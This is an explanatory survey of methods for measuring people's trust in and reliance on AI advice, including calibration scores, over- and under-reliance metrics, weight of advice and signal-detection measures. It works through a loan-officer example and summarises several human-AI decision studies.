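Some researchers instead compute the correlation between trust and reliability across several systems, a method Wischnewski and colleagues prefer. This method has much the same weakness. Suppose the bank has three scoring models that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and an officer believes they are right 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. The correlation is 1, although she overestimates the worst model's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

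Other studies in the survey compared people's behaviour with ideal behaviour instead of measuring stated trust. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers calculated how many images a person should leave to the aid for the best combination of speed and accuracy. In one condition, leaving 18 images to the aid counted as over-trust and leaving 10 counted as under-trust. This method sets a standard for how much reliance is too much, but it doesn't measure trust directly. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a person may leave more images to the aid simply to save effort.

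### Asking for a probability

To compare trust with reliability directly, the evaluator has to measure both in the same unit. After each recommendation, the officer answers a question such as "How likely is it that this recommendation is right?" with a number from 0% to 100%. This covers less than a trust questionnaire (it leaves out the developers' intentions, for example), but the evaluator can check every answer against what happened.

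There are four common ways to summarise the answers.

The *average gap* is the average stated probability minus the share of recommendations that were right. If officers say 85% on average and the system is right on 80% of the files, the gap is +5 points, which means slight overtrust. The evaluator can compute the gap separately for each group of applicants.

A *calibration curve* shows which stated probabilities produce the gap. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of right recommendations in each bin against the average stated probability. With perfect calibration, all the points lie on the diagonal, so when officers call recommendations 70% likely to be right, 70% of them are. Points below the diagonal mean overtrust.

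*Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the curve into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |pₖ − aₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, pₖ is the average stated probability in that bin, and aₖ is the share of the bin's recommendations that were right.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong:

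Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but they can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose two officers, User 1 and User 2, each see 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right, and estimate the chance that each one is right. User 1 says 0.75 every time. User 2 says 0.9 whenever the system is right and 0.3 whenever it is wrong.

| | User 1 | User 2 |
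|---|---|---|
| Stated probability on the 75 right recommendations | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Stated probability on the 25 wrong recommendations | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Average stated probability | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average gap | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.03 |

The Brier scores work out as follows:

User 1: 0.75 × (0.75 − 1)² + 0.25 × (0.75 − 0)² = 0.1875

User 2: 0.75 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.25 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.03

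User 1 is perfectly calibrated, because the system is right on exactly 75% of the files that got a 0.75. But User 1 has no discernment, because good and bad recommendations get the same number. User 2 rates the good recommendations 0.1 too low and the bad ones 0.3 too high, which gives an ECE of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. User 2's answers are still much more useful. If both officers follow every recommendation they think is more likely right than wrong, and do the opposite otherwise, User 1 will make the right decision on 75 files and User 2 on all 100.

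The Brier score favours User 2 because it rewards both calibration and discernment. If the evaluator groups together all answers with the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

In this formula, wₖ is the share of answers in group k and a is the system's overall accuracy. The first term penalizes poor calibration, and the second rewards sorting the recommendations into groups with different accuracy. Both terms are zero for User 1, while User 2 has a penalty of 0.03 and a reward of 0.1875.

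The last part, a(1 − a), depends only on the system. It is 0.1875 for a system that is right 75% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Someone who has no discernment and always states the system's true accuracy will therefore get a much better Brier score with the second system. To compare Brier scores from studies with different AI accuracy, an evaluator has to adjust for this, for example by reporting how far each score falls below a(1 − a).

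The Brier score also works as a basis for a bonus, because an officer gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. An officer who believes a recommendation is 75% likely to be right can expect a score of 0.1875 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.25 if she says 100%. A bonus for a small average gap would pay User 1 and User 2 the same.

With small samples, ECE makes individuals look badly calibrated even when they are not. Suppose an officer judges 40 files and her answers are spread evenly over ten bins, four in each. In one bin she said 75% all four times, and each of those recommendations really had a 75% chance of being right. The share that turn out right will still differ from 75% by about 16 points on average, by chance. It is therefore better to pool the answers of many people or use only a few wide bins.

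Asking the question can also change what people do, as it did for some participants in the lie-detection experiment. To measure natural reliance, an evaluator could ask for probabilities on a random subset of the files and compare decisions on the rest.

### What people think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used this method in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States. For each of 40 questions, each participant saw a language model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

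The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer, which participants never saw. They measured discernment with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. If ties count as half, User 1's AUC is 0.5 and User 2's is 1. Signal detection theory, from psychology, has related measures for yes-or-no decisions.

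| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The last column shows results for 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations and judged the answers only slightly better than guessing. Their calibration error was also much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models. People who thought they knew a subject well were not significantly better than others at judging GPT-3.5's answers in it (AUC 0.600 versus 0.579).

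The overestimation is harder to interpret than the poor discernment. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread fairly evenly over the models' levels of confidence, and the models answered only 55%, 50% and 63% of them correctly. A participant who roughly knew how accurate GPT-3.5 was on ordinary questions could look overtrusting on a set with so many difficult ones. The choice of questions affects AUC less, because AUC only compares right answers with wrong ones within the set.

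In a second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Participants rated answers as more likely to be correct when the model wrote that it was sure, and when its explanations were longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was.

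The researchers then kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Calibration and discernment were both better in these trials than with ordinary explanations. This was a re-analysis, and no group of participants used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence, so the effect could differ in real use.

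But better judgments about the AI did not lead to better answers. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Their accuracy was no higher in the trials with matched wording. They could tell somewhat better when the model was likely to be wrong, but they did not know the right answer either. Loan officers, who know their subject and have only two options, could probably make more use of the same information.

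These models are now old, and the size of the gaps may well differ for current ones. A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one method of measuring confidence, across 30 combinations of model and task. It also describes an example model that is wrong 25% of the time but has well-calibrated confidence. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its right ones. So even users who knew exactly how confident a model was would often accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

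### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Trust scores strongly predict what people say they will do. In the first two studies of *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, statistical models that included the Jian score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the AI. But participants had only read a description of the system, and they rated statements such as "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" within the same few minutes. The strong link is unsurprising because the statements are so similar, and nobody observed how participants actually behaved with the system.

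The link is weaker for reported use. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, trust correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used generative AI, so it accounted for about 19% of the variance in reported use. Some of the correlation may arise because frequent use leads to trust.

Studies that recorded behaviour have had mixed results on whether it matches stated trust. Körber found in a driving simulator that trust ratings predicted how much people relied on an automated driving system, and trust was also associated with acceptance in Daly's command-post experiment. But Wischnewski and colleagues describe several studies in which trust and behaviour did not match. In one, people rated a more human-like system as more benevolent but did not rely on it more than on the others. In another, a higher workload made people rely more on the system. In a third, a permanent fault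 in a simulated production plant lowered operators' trust but not their performance, because they compensated with their own skill and extra work.

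## Measuring reliance from people's decisions

In a two-step design, the evaluator records the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer for each case. The idea comes from research on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes these older studies, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

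### Eight patterns

On a yes-or-no question, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table shows invented results for a loan officer who judged from 200 old files whether each customer had repaid.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 100 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
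| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

The officer and the AI initially agreed on 120 files, and she kept her answer on all of them. They disagreed on the other 80. The AI was right on 50 of these, and she switched to its answer on 20 of those 50. She was right on the remaining 30, where she kept her answer on 24 and switched to the AI's on 6.

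When a task has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. A participant choosing among three diseases could switch from one wrong diagnosis to another, and an evaluator should count these cases separately.

### The common metrics

The next table gives the usual metrics, computed from these counts. The last column shows how many of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used each metric.

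| Metric | Calculation | Result | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | (100 + 30) ÷ 200 | 65% | |
| Accuracy of the AI | (100 + 50) ÷ 200 | 75% | |
| Accuracy of final answers | (100 + 20 + 24) ÷ 200 | 72% | 16 |
| Agreement: final answers that match the advice | (100 + 20 + 6 + 20) ÷ 200 | 73% | 8 |
| Switching: changes to the AI's answer after disagreement | (20 + 6) ÷ 80 | 32.5% | 8 |
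| Accuracy after disagreement | (20 + 24) ÷ 80 | 55% | 5 |
| Over-reliance: wrong advice followed | (6 + 20) ÷ 50 | 52% | 13 |
| Under-reliance: right advice rejected | 30 ÷ 150 | 20% | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 20 ÷ 50 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 24 ÷ 30 | 0.80 | 9 |

The advice raised the officer's accuracy by 7 points, but the AI alone would have done 3 points better than the two together.

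The 73% agreement rate overstates the AI's influence, because the officer already agreed with it on 60% of the files before she saw its advice. The switching rate counts only the files where she first disagreed. But it doesn't separate good switches from bad ones, so it would still be 32.5% if all 26 switches had been mistakes.

Accuracy after disagreement does depend on who was right. The officer scored 55% on these 80 files by choosing case by case. She would have scored 37.5% by always keeping her own answer and 62.5% by always following the AI.

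*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the last two metrics in the table. RAIR is the share of a person's initial errors that they correct when the AI is right. RSR is the share of their initial right answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. Both are 1 for someone who always makes the right choice after a disagreement.

### Why over-reliance can be 52% or 20%

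The officer gave a wrong final answer on 26 of the 50 files with wrong advice, so her over-reliance is 52% by the definition in the table. But on 20 of those 26 files, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. Her first answer was right on 30 of the 50 files, and she changed it to a wrong one after seeing the advice on only 6 of them, or 20%. This second figure is 1 minus RSR.

Under-reliance has the same ambiguity. Raees and Papangelis's list of formulas includes another version, which divides both kinds of error by the number of initial disagreements.

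| Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 26 ÷ 50 = 52% | 30 ÷ 150 = 20% |
| Only cases where the officer and the AI first disagreed and the AI was wrong, or right | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| All initial disagreements | 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5% | 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% |

The choice of definition can reverse the practical conclusion. Under the definition in the first row, the officer's main problem is accepting bad advice, so the bank should train her to be more sceptical. The other two rows suggest that she rejects too much good advice. (Some researchers instead define over-reliance as a loss in payoff compared with what a rational decision-maker would earn.) An evaluator who publishes all eight counts lets readers compute whichever version they need.

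### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies into three views, which differ mainly in how they treat cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

Under the *traditional view*, used in 10 studies, following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice are appropriate, whatever the person thought beforehand. This gives the 52% figure. Because this measure uses only the advice and the final answer, it also works when people see the advice immediately and never give a first answer.

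The *appropriateness view*, also used in 10 studies, is Schemmer and colleagues' approach. It leaves out all 120 files on which the officer and the AI first agreed, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason: it matters whether an AI persuaded someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

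But leaving out cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's could hide some harm. An officer with doubts about a file might have checked it again if the AI had not confirmed her wrong answer. A two-step design won't show this effect in her answers unless some officers can revise theirs without seeing advice.

The *dominance view*, used in 2 studies, keeps all eight patterns and labels each as beneficial or detrimental. It measures how strongly the technology sways people, and whether for better or worse. Its labels can confuse readers who know the other views. For example, correcting one's own error by following correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance", although the other two views count it as appropriate.

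### What RAIR and RSR showed in an experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their metrics in a two-step experiment with 200 participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone got the AI's advice, and about half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's prediction. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half of them.

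| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 30% | 39% |
| RSR | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The increase in RAIR was barely significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more often. This is possible, but the experiment could easily have missed a real fall in RSR. Each participant had only about four cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong, so one decision changed a person's RSR by roughly 25 percentage points.

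They also take the RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the same group's RAIR makes this doubtful. People who saw only the advice mostly stuck to their first answer whether or not the AI was right. They kept 72% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and 70% of their wrong answers when it was right.

Schemmer and colleagues' demanding standard for appropriate reliance requires the team to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Neither group met it, since final answers were not significantly more accurate than people's first answers.

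A high RSR can also coincide with a large loss of accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, argues that RAIR and RSR describe how people use advice, but that an evaluator also needs to know how accurate their final decisions are when the AI is wrong. He suggests comparing first and final accuracy on those cases. On the 50 files with wrong advice, our loan officer was right on 30 before she saw the advice and 24 afterwards, so her accuracy fell from 60% to 48% despite an RSR of 0.80. On the 150 files with right advice, it rose from 67% to 80%.

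Both comparisons are necessary because someone who ignores the AI completely will do no worse when it is wrong. In data on art judgments that Liu re-analysed, participants who were harmed less by misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

With several participants, the evaluator must also decide how to combine their scores. Suppose one officer keeps her only eligible right answer, and another keeps 2 out of 10. The average of their RSRs is 60%, but the pooled RSR is 3 out of 11, or 27%. Averaging gives the first officer's single decision, which may have been luck, as much weight as the second officer's ten, while pooling gives more weight to people with more eligible cases. Either way, the evaluator should leave out anyone with no eligible cases instead of counting their RSR as zero.

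### Numerical answers

If the officer recommends an amount to lend, she can move part of the way towards the AI's advice. The usual metric for this is *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant first recommends $10,000, the AI advises $16,000 and she settles on $13,000. She moved $3,000 across the $6,000 gap between her first figure and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 3,000 ÷ 6,000 = 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) used the metric to measure how far people revised their answers for the monthly payment needed to reach a financial goal after seeing GPT's average answer.

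*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why reliance can't be measured only by how close the final answer is to the advice. Two officers might both end at $15,500, close to the AI's $16,000. If one started at $10,000, her weight of advice is 0.92. If the other started at $15,400, his is only 0.17, because he was already close to the AI's figure and moved just $100 of the remaining $600.

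The formula doesn't work when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also gives extreme results when the two are very close. An officer who starts at $15,900 and drops to $15,700 after seeing advice of $16,000 has a weight of −2. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This stops a few extreme cases from dominating the average, but it treats moving away from the advice as ignoring it.

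*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) checked how much these choices mattered in an experiment with 69 participants. With values limited to between 0 and 1, the average weight was 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.42 for a human expert. Excluding cases where the first answer was close to the advice changed these averages by at most 0.02. The differences between the three advisers were not statistically significant.

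An average weight of advice of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or that 40% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it, so an evaluator should also report the distribution. Like the switching rate, weight of advice doesn't show whether the advice was good. On yes-or-no questions where the person and the AI initially disagree, weight of advice can only be 0 or 1, so its average equals the switching rate.

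### Following more advice and making better decisions

People can follow more advice without getting any better at choosing which advice to follow. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how the two are related for yes-or-no decisions. They use *adherence* for the share of recommendations that a person's final decisions match, which is the same as the agreement metric above. An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation. Final accuracy is then

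AI accuracy + right overrides − wrong overrides

where each term is a share of all decisions. The loan officer overrode wrong advice on 24 of the 200 files (12%) and right advice on 30 (15%), so her accuracy was 75% + 12% − 15% = 72%. She would have beaten the AI only if more of her overrides had been right than wrong.

Adherence alone is a poor measure of accuracy. The officer followed 73% of the recommendations. At that rate, she would have been right on 48% of the files if she had overridden only correct advice, and on 98% if she had overridden all the incorrect advice and as little correct advice as possible. Overriding the same number of recommendations at random would give an average accuracy of 61.5%.

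Schoeffer and colleagues turn the officer's place in this range into a score, Q, for the quality of reliance:

Q = (final accuracy − lowest possible accuracy) ÷ (highest − lowest possible accuracy)

For the officer, Q = (72 − 48) ÷ (98 − 48) = 0.48. Random overriding would give a Q of 0.27 here, not 0.5, so she did better than chance. The lowest and highest possible final accuracy both depend on the AI's accuracy, so Q does too, although Schoeffer and colleagues say that it does not and can therefore be compared between studies. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, the same adherence and final accuracy would give a Q of 0.72.

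They also define over-reliance differently, as adherence above the AI's accuracy, and under-reliance as adherence below it, because the adherence of someone with perfect judgment would equal the AI's accuracy. By this definition, the loan officer slightly under-relies (73% adherence against 75% accuracy), even though she followed more than half of the wrong advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues show why this matters when testing a new design by imagining two kinds of explanation for an AI that is right 70% of the time. Without explanations, people follow a random half of its recommendations and are right 50% of the time. Each kind of explanation raises their accuracy to 60%. The table shows how each does this over 100 recommendations.

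| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed | 0 | 30 |
| Right advice overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 30 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 60% | 60% |

With explanation A, people catch all of the AI's errors but also reject a lot of good advice. With explanation B, they catch none of the errors, and their accuracy rises only because they follow a fairly good AI more often. Measured by accuracy alone, the two explanations would look equally good, but B wouldn't help a bank that keeps officers to catch the system's mistakes.

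Real experiments can resemble B. In one that Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed, the AI was right about 67% of the time, and participants who saw static explanations followed 86% of its recommendations. They overrode correct advice in 10% of all decisions and wrong advice in only 4%. Their final accuracy was 61.5%, slightly below the roughly 62% expected if they had overridden the AI at random at the same rate.

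*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photos with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so their agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. But people who saw the sources agree followed the advice more often, and seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the extra detail made the advice more persuasive without making errors easier to detect.

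*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar but statistically uncertain pattern on visual puzzles. People who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84% of the AI's right answers but recovered from only 16% of its wrong ones. For people who saw the AI's predicted probabilities, the figures were 76% and 38%.

Small studies can also make people look better than they are. Suppose an AI is right on 7 out of 10 cases and a person follows 7 of its recommendations, chosen at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

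Their method needs only the AI's accuracy, people's adherence and their final accuracy, so it also works when people see the advice immediately. This can be an advantage. In an image-classification experiment they also re-analysed, people who first answered alone followed the AI less and ended up less accurate than people who saw its advice from the start.

### Measuring the AI's influence

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes further indices meant to separate what the AI changed from what people would have decided anyway. The paper applies them to four earlier two-step studies, in which 330 clinicians made about 15,000 decisions in total while assessing endoscopy videos, spine X-rays, recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) and knee MRI scans.

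| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Changes to match the AI, as a share of all cases | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Odds of being right with the AI ÷ odds without it | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
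| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Agreement with the AI was almost the same for X-rays and MRI scans, but the X-ray readers changed their answers to match it about six times as often. Most of the agreement on MRI scans existed before the radiologists saw its advice.

The *influence index* measures this difference by subtracting the first answers' agreement with the AI from the final answers' agreement with it, after correcting both for chance agreement. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the loan data, chance agreement is 50%. The officer's corrected agreement then rises from (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 0.20 to (73 − 50) ÷ 50 = 0.46, which gives an influence index of 0.26.

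This index doesn't show whether the influence was good. If all 26 of the officer's switches had followed wrong advice, the index would still be 0.26, but her accuracy would have fallen to 52%. Campagner and colleagues sometimes treat a high index as evidence of better decisions, but the odds of a right answer, shown in the table, measure that more directly. Those odds doubled for the X-ray readers and barely changed for the MRI readers.

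The two bias indices are closely related to RAIR and RSR. *Self-anchoring bias* compares how often people rejected right advice after a wrong first answer with how often they accepted it. *Automation bias* compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept their answer. Both are ratios of odds calculated over all cases, and values well above 1 indicate a bias. For the loan officer, the self-anchoring bias is (30 ÷ 170) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 1.59 and the automation bias is (6 ÷ 194) ÷ (24 ÷ 176) = 0.23.

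Campagner and colleagues argue that these indices can be more precise than RAIR and RSR because they use all 200 cases. But the officer is right and the AI is wrong in only 30 of those cases, and the other 170 provide no more information about what she does in that situation.

The MRI readers' self-anchoring bias of 6.94 means they usually rejected the advice when it could have corrected them. Campagner and colleagues suggest making such users more aware of what the AI can do. But these radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time, so they had little reason to defer to it in general. They needed a way to tell when to take its disagreement seriously.

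The indices that add most to the older metrics also use people's confidence. Campagner and colleagues count it as appropriate reliance if the AI confirms a right answer and the person becomes more confident, or if both are wrong and the person becomes less confident. Their index therefore includes cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, which RAIR and RSR leave out. But an officer who is already certain of a right answer cannot become more confident, so the index scores her reliance as inappropriate when the AI agrees with her.

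This may be one reason for some odd results. The researchers' chance-corrected index of *appropriate influence* was negative for X-rays (−0.22), endoscopy (−0.05) and MRI scans (−0.59), which would mean that people used the advice less appropriately than chance would predict. Yet their accuracy rose in all three tasks.

The comparison between tasks is also weaker than it looks from the totals. About 12,000 of the decisions came from endoscopy, while the X-ray results came from seven people who each read 12 images. The listed groups add up to 314 people instead of 330. Differences within a task can be as large as those between tasks. For example, among ECG readers who saw advice without explanations, novices changed their answers to match the AI in 25% of cases and experts in 6%.

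## Separating willingness to follow advice from discernment

Suppose the bank redesigns its screen, and the officers' RAIR rises by 20 points while their RSR falls by 17. They are following more advice, but the two rates alone don't show whether they have become better at judging it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a faint signal from noise, converts the two rates into separate measures of discernment and willingness to follow advice.

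### Two rates, two measures

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI systems and have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. To apply it to advice, the evaluator takes only the cases where the person and the AI first disagree and computes two rates:

H = share of right advice that the person adopts

F = share of wrong advice that the person adopts

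On yes-or-no questions, H equals RAIR and F equals 1 minus RSR. The loan officer with 200 files adopted 20 of 50 right recommendations and 6 of 30 wrong ones, so her H is 0.40 and her F is 0.20.

The theory assumes that each recommendation strikes the officer as more or less convincing, and that she adopts it if it passes her personal threshold. Right and wrong recommendations both vary in how convincing they seem, along bell curves of equal width, but the right ones are more convincing on average. Discernment, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is her distance from the midpoint between the two centres:

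d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.40) = −0.25 and z(0.20) = −0.84. The officer's d′ is therefore −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59, and her c is (0.25 + 0.84) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

Someone with a d′ of 0 adopts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means a person tends to keep her own answer, and a negative c means she tends to take the AI's. So the officer has some discernment but is reluctant to change her mind.

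Even 200 files are too few to measure her discernment well. With 50 and 30 usable cases, the standard error of her d′ is about 0.32, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 1.21, so she may have no discernment. The standard error of c is half as large, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that she is reluctant to follow advice.

Very small samples can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *Interacting with fallible AI*, a study of distrust and AI errors, avoids this by adding 0.5 to every count. Someone who adopts none of four wrong recommendations then gets an F of 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10 instead of 0, and someone who adopts one gets 0.30. Adopting that one recommendation changes d′ by 0.76, which is more than the loan officer's total score. The study also uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all participants' scores together and shows how uncertain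 each one is. The model helps when people see much more right advice than wrong advice.

### The same discernment with a new screen

Suppose the officer judges the same 200 files with a second interface, starting from the same first answers.

| | First interface | Second interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted (H) | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40 | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60 |
| Wrong advice adopted (F) | 6 ÷ 30 = 0.20 | 11 ÷ 30 = 0.37 |
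| Discernment (d′) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 74.5% |

The second interface made her more willing to follow advice but no better at judging it. Her accuracy still went up. The officer and the AI were both right at first on 50% of the files, only the AI was right on 25%, and only the officer was right on 15%, so if she never changes an answer the AI agrees with,

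final accuracy = 50% + 25% × H + 15% × (1 − F)

Adopting more advice of both kinds increases the number of disagreements she gets right here because the AI is right in 50 of the 80. If the AI had been right in only 30, the same change in H and F would have lowered the number she got right from 52 to about 50.

Greater willingness to follow the AI can raise her accuracy only slightly above the 75% that the AI achieves alone. With a d′ of 0.59, the best possible threshold would give her about 76%. If her discernment doubled and she used the best threshold for it, she would reach nearly 80%. A bank could therefore keep its officers from making decisions less accurate than the AI's by encouraging them to follow it, but it has to improve their discernment if it wants them to do noticeably better than the AI alone.

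### Advice compared with independent judgments

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest application of these measures to human-AI teams, suggests that people are usually too reluctant to follow AI advice. It combined 10 datasets, totaling 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time.

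The researchers compared this with a procedure in which nobody sees advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure by pairing people who had worked without AI. It was more accurate than giving people advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

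Berger and colleagues explain the result mainly by people's poor discernment. Their averages suggest that willingness matters more.

| | People with advice | Independent tiebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | 0.63 | −0.31 |

By the formulas above, the tiebreakers were hardly better than people with advice at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they sided with the AI far more often. This helped because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. The tiebreakers were also right in about 21, compared with about 17.5 for people with advice, so accepting the AI's answer every time would on average have worked as well as asking a second person. These figures are rough because a d′ computed from averages over very different tasks can differ from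 the average d′.

The individual datasets show why a bank should look at both willingness and discernment. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so people could have matched the tiebreaker procedure just by following the AI's advice more often. On a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their threshold was already close to neutral, and only much better discernment would have helped. In the datasets that included explanations of the AI's advice, the explanations did not consistently improve discernment or make people more willing to follow the advice.

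Some of the reluctance may come from how the researchers computed H and F. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without AI, so the researchers couldn't see whether anyone changed their mind and estimated it from group averages. If 40% of the people without advice disagreed with the AI on a case, but only 30% of those with advice did, they counted a quarter of the disagreements as adopted advice. When everyone without advice already agreed with the AI, the researchers set the adoption rate to zero, even though nobody had any advice to reject. In a dataset of news headlines, they also counted the AI as wrong whenever it said it was unsure, even though an unsure response gave people no wrong answer to adopt.

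The tiebreaker procedure takes more work, since a second person has to look at 20% to 49% of cases. It also fails when people are bad at the task. It did worse than advice with explanations in 3 of 16 comparisons, all on the hotel reviews, where the tiebreakers were little better than chance. For the loan bank, the procedure would make most sense with a few senior officers as tiebreakers, because the gains were larger when the second person was good at the task.

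### A threshold for the decision itself

Researchers also use d′ and c to describe how people judge the cases, which changes what the two measures mean. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. A "hit" meant detecting a theme, whether or not the AI had pointed to it. c therefore measured how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present.

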